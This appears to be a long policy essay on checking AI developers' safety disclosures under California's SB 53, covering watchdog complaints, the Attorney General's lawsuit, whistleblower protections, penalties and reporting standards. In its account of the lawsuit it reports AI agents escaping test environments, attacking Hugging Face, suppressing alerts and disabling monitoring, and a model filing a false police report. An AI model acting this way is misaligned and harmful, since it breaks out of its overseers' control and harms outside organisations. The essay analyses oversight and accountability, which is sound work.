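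In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the decision to the attack and to tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was close to the Critical threshold. The Midas Project's complaint may have contributed to the decision but was probably not the main cause.

### The missing risk tiers

By then OpenAI had a second document for critics to check. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53 and the EU's rules, the company committed to assess each new model for four risks:

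- cyber offense
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

It would place the model in a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine which safeguards the company had to use.

OpenAI published that framework in May 2026, then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in another Fortune article, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that none of the three system cards gives a tier for any of the four risks. Midas alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

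OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

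That reply works fairly well for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because both frameworks cover them. It works badly for loss of control, which Midas pointed out OpenAI does not assess as a separate risk under its Preparedness Framework. Astra's system card describes real-time monitoring for misaligned behavior. But *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, an article in the Romanian business publication Capital, reports Midas's analysis that without a tier, readers cannot tell whether this monitoring is what OpenAI promised for a model as risky as Astra.

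Midas could find the gap with a form check, because anyone can search a document for a missing rating. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, the question is whether it met SB 53's duty to summarize the results of catastrophic risk assessments. OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness ratings are an adequate summary, but that argument is weaker for a risk the ratings leave out. The Attorney General could demand dated records to find out whether the tiers exist, without anyone having to judge how dangerous Astra is.

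The state has not publicly taken up this complaint either. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September, but it concerned the Hugging Face attack, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He sued in November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also centers on the attack, and neither article mentions the missing tiers.

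### What ten readers can find

Suppose ten people read a system card independently, and each has a 10% chance of spotting a particular flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 65%. With 20 readers, that chance rises to about 88%. A group of mediocre readers can therefore do better than one good reader, and this is the main appeal of publishing safety documents.

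The calculation assumes that readers work separately. If five of the ten repeat what the other five conclude, the chance of finding the flaw falls to 41%. Readers may also share a blind spot. A hundred programmers could read a chapter on biological weapons without noticing that an experiment was too easy.

*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, shows how much a careful reader can learn from Astra's system card alone. OpenAI's models refuse some dangerous questions, so the company counts refusals as successes to calculate an upper limit on what a model can do. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 30 therefore scores 80. If its successor also answers 50 correctly but refuses 40, it scores 90 without having shown any more knowledge. The reviewer concluded that Astra's few large gains on these tests probably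 came from this adjustment, but admitted lacking the time and biological expertise to judge OpenAI's choice of tests or where the Critical threshold should be.

No number of readers can find a flaw in a document that omits the evidence of it. Nobody could have learned from OpenAI's system cards how many times the company had lost control of its agents during testing. The public found out from California's lawsuit that the number was at least 80. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), even the state says it doesn't know the full extent of OpenAI's violations, which it blames on the company's "lack of transparency".

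Specific commitments help outside readers even when a company doesn't keep them, because readers can notice an omission if they know what the document should contain. OpenAI had committed to assign a tier for loss of control, so Midas could see that it was missing, though Midas could not work out which tier Astra belonged in.

More readers also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of the ten readers has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a serious flaw in a sound system card. At least one of them would then raise a false alarm on about 40% of sound cards. If 20 out of 100 system cards had the flaw, the readers would find about 13 of them and raise false alarms about 32 sound cards. A regulator that could not tell these apart would spend most of its time on false alarms.

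In 1994, McCubbins and Arthur Lupia studied when legislators can learn from an alarm without knowing the facts themselves. They found that it helps if the person raising the alarm shares the legislators' goals or would be penalized for lying. The kind of complaint also matters, because a California official with no knowledge of AI can confirm that a rating is missing but would need an expert to decide whether a biology test was too easy. Watchdogs are therefore most useful to such an official when they complain about form and consistency.

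### Raters, evaluators and reporters

Raters read many companies' documents and condense them into scores, as SaferAI did with the twelve safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares developers and recommends changes to each. It describes Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed, but recommends that the company reverse its retreat from the pledge to pause and replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Legislators who have no time to read the frameworks can use these judgments.

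Raters mostly judge whether a company's practices are adequate, and they take the company's facts on trust. The institute credited OpenAI with "strong external testing" in an index published in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The praise may have been fair to OpenAI's arrangements with outside testers, but readers could not learn from it how securely the company isolated its own tests. The institute also campaigns on AI policy and called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful systems, so skeptical readers might discount its low grades as others discount a developer's praise for itself.

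Evaluators with access to a developer's systems can check facts that raters have to take on trust. On November 16, the day California filed its lawsuit, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study how AI models behave. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators are allowed to use unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and to question the researchers responsible.

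Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- Training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

No outside reader could check any of these from a system card.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two public reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may tell readers when a redaction or a refusal to confirm something has weakened its conclusions, which is valuable because it lets Apollo at least alert them that something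 is missing.

According to thezvi, the four organizations are credible, but the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI also controls what the evaluators see. For example, it limited the period METR could examine when investigating the Hugging Face attack. The current agreements cover only a first phase, and an evaluator that wants to take part in later ones has a reason to avoid conflict with OpenAI. The evaluators' findings may still be accurate, but OpenAI can end the work even though it is the company most affected by them.

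Reporters don't need the developer's permission, but they need sources. For *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky interviewed 18 people about OpenAI's political strategy, and many asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation. Readers can't assess an anonymous source, so they have to trust the reporter.

Reporters also get companies to respond. Most of OpenAI's public replies to Midas are statements its spokespeople gave to Fortune. In February, Fortune updated its story to move OpenAI's denial higher and to say in the headline that the company disputed the claim. A small watchdog writing on its own website might have received no reply.

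Publicity about an incident can also bring in officials with legal powers. On August 4, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, several state attorneys general demanded that it preserve its records. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) covers any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing, and warns that failing to keep them could lead to court sanctions. The officials could make this demand without understanding how the agents had escaped. But the public knew about the attack only because the companies involved had disclosed it. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and SB 53 had not required any of these disclosures.

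### What employees can safely report

Employees are the best remedy for omitted facts because they can see what developers leave out. SB 53's section on whistleblowers protects only "covered employees", who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, notes that California's general labor law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government. Since SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework, any employee can now report that to the Attorney General and be protected.

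Suppose a software engineer at OpenAI has reasonable cause to believe that nobody assigned Astra a tier for loss of control. The engineer could report this and sue if OpenAI retaliated, even without working on safety. If the engineer thinks OpenAI followed its framework but the framework is dangerously weak, there may be no violation to report. Only a covered employee could then claim protection, and only for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The wider protection therefore covers reports that a company departed from its framework or made false statements, but not reports that the framework itself is inadequate, which get only the narrower protection.

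Contractors and outside evaluators who ran the same tests would generally have no protection in either case. This is a serious gap, because AI companies often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. The expert group that advised Governor Newsom had recommended protecting contractors.

Legislators narrowed the protection between September 2 and September 5, 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told its reporter that AI companies had raised concerns about bad publicity and leaked trade secrets. He defended the result as a balance, arguing that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. State Senator Scott Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

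Critics were disappointed, and Tracy Rosenberg of the group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a safety problem could cause so much damage. The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard.

Some of this criticism goes too far. Employees are also protected when they report a violation of the law before anyone is hurt, although the Public Press reported that they are protected only if harm has already occurred or they predict a catastrophe. They don't have to prove that a catastrophe will happen, since the act requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. LawAI still expects the high threshold to discourage people. An engineer who fears an accident that could kill 20 people cannot be confident that the law covers a warning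 about it.

Employees who complain anonymously inside the company may also be identified. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to find out who they are, which may be easy if only a few people can use the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone could therefore follow the procedure correctly, be identified and still have no claim under the act.

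The penalties for retaliation are also small. The California Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, one-hundredth of SB 53's maximum fine for breaking its disclosure rules. A successful lawsuit could cost the company more, but the employee would first have to risk their job and perhaps a long legal fight. SB 53 does not address employees' shares in the company, which can be worth far more than a salary. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

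### Who pays for the alarm?

Nobody makes money by finding that a risk tier is missing. If a watchdog's complaint leads to better safeguards, everyone benefits, whether or not they funded it. Donors therefore have to pay for most of this work. For example, a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported the Public Press's investigation of SB 53. Small groups must also choose what to watch. Besides reading OpenAI's system cards, Johnston has spent time exposing covert online campaigns against critics of the AI industry, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*.

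Critics also face legal pressure. In 2025, OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI company. OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding some of its critics. It used the case to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, citing NBC News.

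Johnston said someone came to his home in Oklahoma and demanded every message and document related to OpenAI's governance and investors. According to Mint, he said OpenAI in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee that Midas had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Encode also received a subpoena. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics while the state was debating SB 53.

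Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. That is a legitimate question in a lawsuit, and a secret campaign funded by a competitor would be worth exposing. But Encode and Midas both denied taking Musk's money, and Johnston said he would have answered the question if OpenAI had asked. A demand for his contacts goes well beyond finding out who paid him. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that it "doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

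A subpoena can harm a critic even if the critic wins. Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover Midas after news coverage of the case. An employee thinking of talking to a watchdog might also worry that the conversation could end up in court. Midas still made its main allegations in 2026, but nobody can count the people who decided not to contact it.

In a later, less clear-cut case, Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no political experience, proposed two ballot measures in 2026 to create state watchdogs for AI companies. OpenAI discovered that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic and asked the state's campaign-finance regulator to investigate his connections. Oldham withdrew the measures, citing "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). Voters have an interest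 in knowing who is behind a ballot measure, but Oldham said that he had written the proposals himself and that the family connection was a coincidence, and Anthropic also opposed the measures.

Public attention can protect a critic and push officials to act, but it tends to follow dramatic events. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, his message received more than 100 million views in a day, according to Obsolete. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, as thezvi noted in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. But Coxon's warning named no broken commitment for an official to investigate. The complaint about the missing risk tiers named one that an official could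 confirm in an afternoon, but it would probably attract far less attention.

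## Can an enforcement office without technical staff use what is disclosed?

Only the California Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so a watchdog's complaint about a missing rating or a broken promise has no legal force until his office takes it up. His lawyers can often use a disclosure without technical help, because they can compare it with a calendar, an internal email or an undisputed event. When Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied largely on such comparisons. But it sued under older laws instead of SB 53, and it says OpenAI has still not given it a full account of the incidents.

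Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for his office as California was passing its recent AI laws, according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. An expert could help the lawyers choose cases and write better questions, but one person could not rerun the safety tests of several developers.

### What can a lawyer prove without judging a model?

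The easiest violation to prove is a missing document. Suppose a large developer releases a new frontier model on June 1 and publishes its transparency report on June 20. The release announcement and the report's date are enough to show that the report was late.

Even here, the lawyer has to establish that SB 53 applies. A company's accounts show whether its revenue exceeded $500 million, but developers often don't publish how much computing they used to train a model, so the state may need internal records to show that it passed 10^26 operations. The leading developers are unlikely to dispute this. They are more likely to argue about updates, because a developer must publish a new report only if it has "substantially" modified the model. If extra training makes a model much better at hacking but leaves its name and size unchanged, the lawyer would probably need an expert to show that the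 change was substantial.

A broken promise is almost as easy to prove if the promise was precise. If a developer's framework says that an outside firm will test its security every year, the state can check whether the firm's invoice and report exist. If the promise is vague, the state has to answer technical questions to prove a breach. Anthropic promises in its compliance framework that its security controls are "regularly tested". If the last test had been 14 months ago, the state would need a security specialist to testify that this isn't regular, and Anthropic could find another to testify that it is. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI answered the Midas Project's first complaint by calling its own framework's wording ambiguous.

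Legislators can also make disclosures hard to evaluate by writing vague requirements. Another California law, AB 2013, requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law does not specify how detailed the summary must be, and that the Attorney General had issued no guidance. A state lawyer who thinks a summary is too thin therefore has no agreed standard to cite. The AI company xAI has also challenged the law in court, arguing that it forces the company to disclose trade secrets.

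False statements are the hardest of these violations to prove, because SB 53 excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its test environment has no internet connection, but it does have one. If an engineer had emailed her manager about the connection a week earlier, and the manager approved the announcement anyway, a lawyer can challenge the company's good faith with the email alone. If nobody had looked for a connection, the company may have made the announcement in good faith. The state would then have to show that the announcement was unreasonable, and would need an expert to explain what a competent company would have checked.

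This gives careless developers an advantage, because a company that investigates its own weaknesses creates the records a lawyer needs. The exception's second condition reduces that advantage, since a court can find it unreasonable to make a confident public claim without checking it. But the state can't make that argument from documents alone.

### Why did California sue under older laws?

The California Attorney General filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Its first page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which is a general consumer protection statute, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The caption and opening pages do not mention SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the penalties the state requests also come from the Unfair Competition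 Law.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The nuisance claim concerns harm to a whole community. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

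Bonta's office has several likely reasons for preferring these laws, though it may not have acted on all of them. SB 53 bans false statements only about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own framework. OpenAI could argue that a general assurance about its test environment concerned none of these. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business statements on any subject and has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception. Under that law, the state has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

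The older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides for fines against developers. The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which comes close to alleging an SB 53 violation. If any of those policies are part of the framework OpenAI published for SB 53, breaking them would violate that law too. The state could try to add an SB 53 claim later. It could also use SB 53 indirectly, because courts can treat a violation of almost any other statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

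In 2025, Lily Li, founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that consumers might use SB 53's disclosures as evidence in suits over unfair and deceptive practices. California's case could work similarly, with the Attorney General as plaintiff. Some of OpenAI's assurances about testing may come from system cards and frameworks, in which case SB 53 would have supplied evidence for a suit under another law.

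### Where did the state get its evidence?

The complaint makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for things the state believes but did not witness. Much of the information came from OpenAI.

| Allegation | Main source of the information | Would a court need an expert? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its tests and kept them isolated | OpenAI's public statements | Probably not |
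| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then reports by OpenAI and outside investigators | Not to establish that it happened |
| Agents that OpenAI used internally suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | A report OpenAI published in early October | Yes, to judge whether better monitoring was feasible |
| Agents attacked or entered other organizations' systems | OpenAI and third parties | Sometimes, to judge how serious an intrusion was |
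| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's Office | Yes, if the parties dispute what counts as losing control |
| OpenAI should have foreseen the Hugging Face attack, and its safeguards were inadequate | The state's conclusion from the other evidence | Almost certainly |

A deception case needs the least expertise. OpenAI promised isolated tests, but its agents left the test environment and attacked another company, so Bonta's lawyers can dispute the promise without testing the system themselves. To argue that OpenAI knew of the danger, they can point out that it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

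They also use OpenAI's research. In early November, the company published a finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The finding helps the state argue that OpenAI should have expected problems, but it could also help OpenAI, because a company that publishes such a finding is not hiding the difficulty from the public.

Victims and other outsiders supplied information that OpenAI did not have or had not yet disclosed. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

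The subpoenas seem to have produced much less. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The state says its subpoenas produced publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. Those messages described some incidents only in general terms.

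The state did not have to evaluate a model to do any of this. But its lawyers could rely on contradictions between OpenAI's statements and its record because a public attack had exposed them. A false claim about a model's ability to help with biological weapons might not be exposed by such an event until people had died.

### What can the state still not find out?

Bonta's office knows that OpenAI lost control of its agents about 80 times but says it does not know what happened each time. In the complaint, it accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Without those details, the state cannot say how many of the incidents affected other organizations.

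Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. The accusation is hard to assess from outside, because the state sued about seven weeks after announcing the subpoena, and large companies often take months to hand over documents, especially documents that contain trade secrets. But OpenAI could presumably have produced a list of the incidents quickly if it had already counted them.

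California could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena. Suing also gave it access to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A judge can penalize a company that refuses. For an office with few specialists, the questioning may be the most useful part. The state's lawyers could ask an OpenAI engineer which monitoring tools the company had considered, why it had rejected some, and who had known about the warning signs. The engineer understands the system, so the lawyers would not have to rely on the records alone.

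When Bonta's office announced the lawsuit, it also asked "anyone with information relevant to this case" to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reports. Current and former employees are the most likely to know about incidents that OpenAI has not described.

Technical judgment will become more important as the case proceeds. If the state wins, it will want the judge to order OpenAI to test its models safely, and somebody will have to define "safely". The order could require OpenAI to cut every test off from the internet, to have a person watch the agents, or to stop some tests altogether. Each requirement would have drawbacks, including for safety. Developers remove safeguards in some tests to find out what a model can do, so a badly designed order could leave everyone knowing less about dangerous models. Experts for both sides would have to help the judge decide what is adequate. SB 53 avoids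 that question by letting developers write their own frameworks.

### How does OpenAI respond?

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behavior since the attack. According to the Associated Press, he cited its published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new system for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

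The point about other companies has some support. According to Johnson, METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI's monitoring was typical, the state will have a harder time showing that the company was unusually careless.

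A practice can be unreasonable even if it is common. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugboat owners did not supply radios. That was a negligence case under different law, but a California judge could apply similar reasoning to monitoring that the whole AI industry neglects.

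On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed another lawsuit under the Unfair Competition Law, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) relies partly on news coverage and includes an allegation that a model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits are asking a court to order changes, since private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law. They must also show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. If they cannot, the case could end before any court considers whether the testing was safe.

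No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law. On November 22, Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered the newsletter the next day and mentions no new filing. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer may not come until mid-December or later.

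The lawsuit could discourage developers from publishing bad news, because the state has used OpenAI's admissions against it. OpenAI kept publishing after the investigation began. On September 16, it promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", and it released the two reports on monitoring and supervision in October and November. But all of this came before the lawsuit. If developers now become cautious, a mandate matters more, because they cannot withhold a document that the law requires, although they can write it more vaguely.

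### What is a penalty worth?

News reports in August 2026 put OpenAI's revenue at a rate of about $40 billion a year. At that rate, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would equal about 13 minutes of revenue.

A developer could earn far more than that by violating its framework. Suppose OpenAI skipped a required safeguard to release a model a week early, and the model raised its revenue by 1% that week. It would gain about $7.7 million in sales. Even if the state were certain to discover the violation and win the maximum fine, the added sales would be more than seven times the fine.

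The total could be higher if a court counted several violations. OpenAI's system cards for three models each omitted ratings for four risks. If a court agreed that all twelve omissions were unlawful and counted them separately, the maximum penalty would be $12 million, or less than three hours of OpenAI's revenue. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations of this kind, and no court has yet had to decide.

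The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law. It named two OpenAI entities, so a violation proven against both would cost $5,000. If the court counted only the 80 losses of control, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about five minutes.

Misleading statements could cost much more, because courts may count how often a company made them or how many people they reached. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants, or $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Johnson & Johnson's brochures and other marketing materials could be counted, but it is less clear how a court would count the people misled by a blog post on AI testing. A judge could also reject a very large total as unreasonable.

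The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. At 3% of $40 billion, it would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. OpenAI's actual limit would probably be lower at first, because the AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year and the company has been growing quickly.

An enforcement suit can deter a developer even if the fine is small. A finding that the developer lied about safety could help investors sue, make customers wary and lead legislators to pass stricter laws. The company would also have to spend time and money defending itself. But these consequences don't depend much on whether the fine is $1 million or $100,000, so SB 53's penalties probably add little to the suit's deterrent effect.

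### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

An ordinary consumer agency in New York City enforces an AI disclosure law, Local Law 144, and researchers have measured the results. The law applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Since July 2023, they have been allowed to use a tool only if it was independently audited for bias within the previous year. They must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

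The central calculation is simple. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, its "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants could use the number in a discrimination suit. City officials therefore mainly need to check whether an audit and a notice exist, not judge whether the tool is fair enough.

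In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators searched for these documents at 391 employers and found audit results from 18 (fewer than 5%) and notices from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city's rules define this phrase narrowly. An employer that uses a score as one factor among several, without giving it more weight than any other, may have nothing to publish. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they do not have to tell anyone what they decided. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, uses the tool in an exempt way, or doesn't use one. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

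In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits city agencies, published a report on the city's enforcement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mostly on complaints and had received two. When auditors called the city's 311 helpline to test whether complaints about hiring tools would reach the department, 75% of the calls were misrouted.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, though they could not be sure that all of these were violations, for the reasons Wright and colleagues give. Still, much of the difference seems to come from how carefully each group looked, since neither had to test whether an algorithm was biased. Hiring a few machine learning experts would not have fixed the helpline or made the department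 search more thoroughly.

Local Law 144's fines are also small. An employer pays up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of unlawful use can count as a separate violation. An employer with a poor impact ratio might reasonably risk the fines rather than publish evidence that rejected applicants could use against it.

SB 53's framework requirement should be easier to enforce than New York City's law, because it applies to a handful of large, well-known developers and a missing framework would be conspicuous. California could check all of them in a week, while New York City has thousands of employers to consider. But incident reporting could easily end in null compliance, because a developer decides whether an event meets the narrow definition and does not have to tell the state when it decides that one doesn't.

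### What can the European Union demand?

The EU AI Office can request information that a developer has not chosen to report. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents that a developer must keep about its model, and any further information needed to assess whether the developer is following the law. The Commission must state why it wants the information and set a deadline. The AI Office sent its first binding requests in August 2026, the same month the Commission gained the power to fine these developers.

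A developer that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules. The Commission can impose the fine itself, and the company can then challenge it in the EU's courts. California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but he needs a court order to make an unwilling company comply. OpenAI would probably be less willing to send a regulator blog posts and redacted emails if an incomplete answer could cost it $1.2 billion.

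These powers also help an office that has few specialists of its own. An official could ask a developer to list every time it lost control of a model, with the date, the systems affected and the cause. She could notice that the developer had left out a cause even if she lacked the expertise to understand it. If the answers suggested a serious problem, the AI Office could consult the Act's scientific panel of independent experts or commission an evaluation of the model.

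The EU's system has its own weaknesses. An official who does not know what to ask for may receive thousands of pages that leave out the important one. A developer can also answer accurately but too narrowly. The Commission must generally keep business secrets confidential, so journalists and researchers may never see answers that they could have interpreted better than the official who requested them. The first requests are a few months old, and it may take years of requests, replies and court challenges to learn whether the threat of a large fine produces better answers than California received.

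## Which changes to the rules would make disclosures easier to check?

The California Attorney General's office says OpenAI answered its subpoena with blog posts and redacted messages. The office has little basis for judging such an answer under SB 53, which rarely specifies which facts a developer must disclose. Rules that named those facts would let officials without technical training notice omissions and would help outside experts check whether results are correct. They would help much less in judging whether safety measures are adequate, because a reporting form cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

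### Standard fields for test results

A system card can report that a model scored 59% on a virology test without giving readers any way to tell whether that is alarming. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose 28 facts that developers should report when they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, to test chemical and biological capabilities. These include the number of questions, the version of the model, the safeguards that were on during the test and how human experts scored.

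The questions are specific, to make boilerplate harder to write. For example, a report has to state what experience the test's question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. A general account of how the company developed the test would not be enough.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the list to three system cards from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with older Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three.

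Even this comparison needs care, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. STREAM requires developers to describe such differences.

OpenAI's card for its o3 model shows how much the version of a test matters. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

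Guessing helps much more on the easier version. A random guess is right 20% of the time when one of five options is correct, but about 3% of the time when any combination of the five could be correct, because there are 31 possible answers. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so OpenAI was not hiding anything. But few readers would have realized that the format could conceal an improvement.

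With standard fields, a legal assistant could run a much more useful form check, because anyone can see that a human score is missing. A truth check would still take an expert, but the expert would have more to work with. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. With so few questions, a model that could answer 60% of all similar questions might easily score from 43% to 77%, so a statistician can use the number of questions to judge how much weight the score deserves. Anthropic gave no example question, so a biologist could not tell whether the test required planning or only memory.

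Developers could adopt much of the list by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 items that Reed and colleagues compared, at least one card met the item at least partly for some test. But Claude Opus 4's card met at most 11 of 23 items for any single test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's met at most 5 of 19.

None of the three cards stated what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Such a statement may be the most useful item for a regulator with few specialists. If a developer announces before testing that a score above 60% will trigger further tests, a lawyer can check whether it ran them. An expert would still have to judge whether 60% was a sensible threshold.

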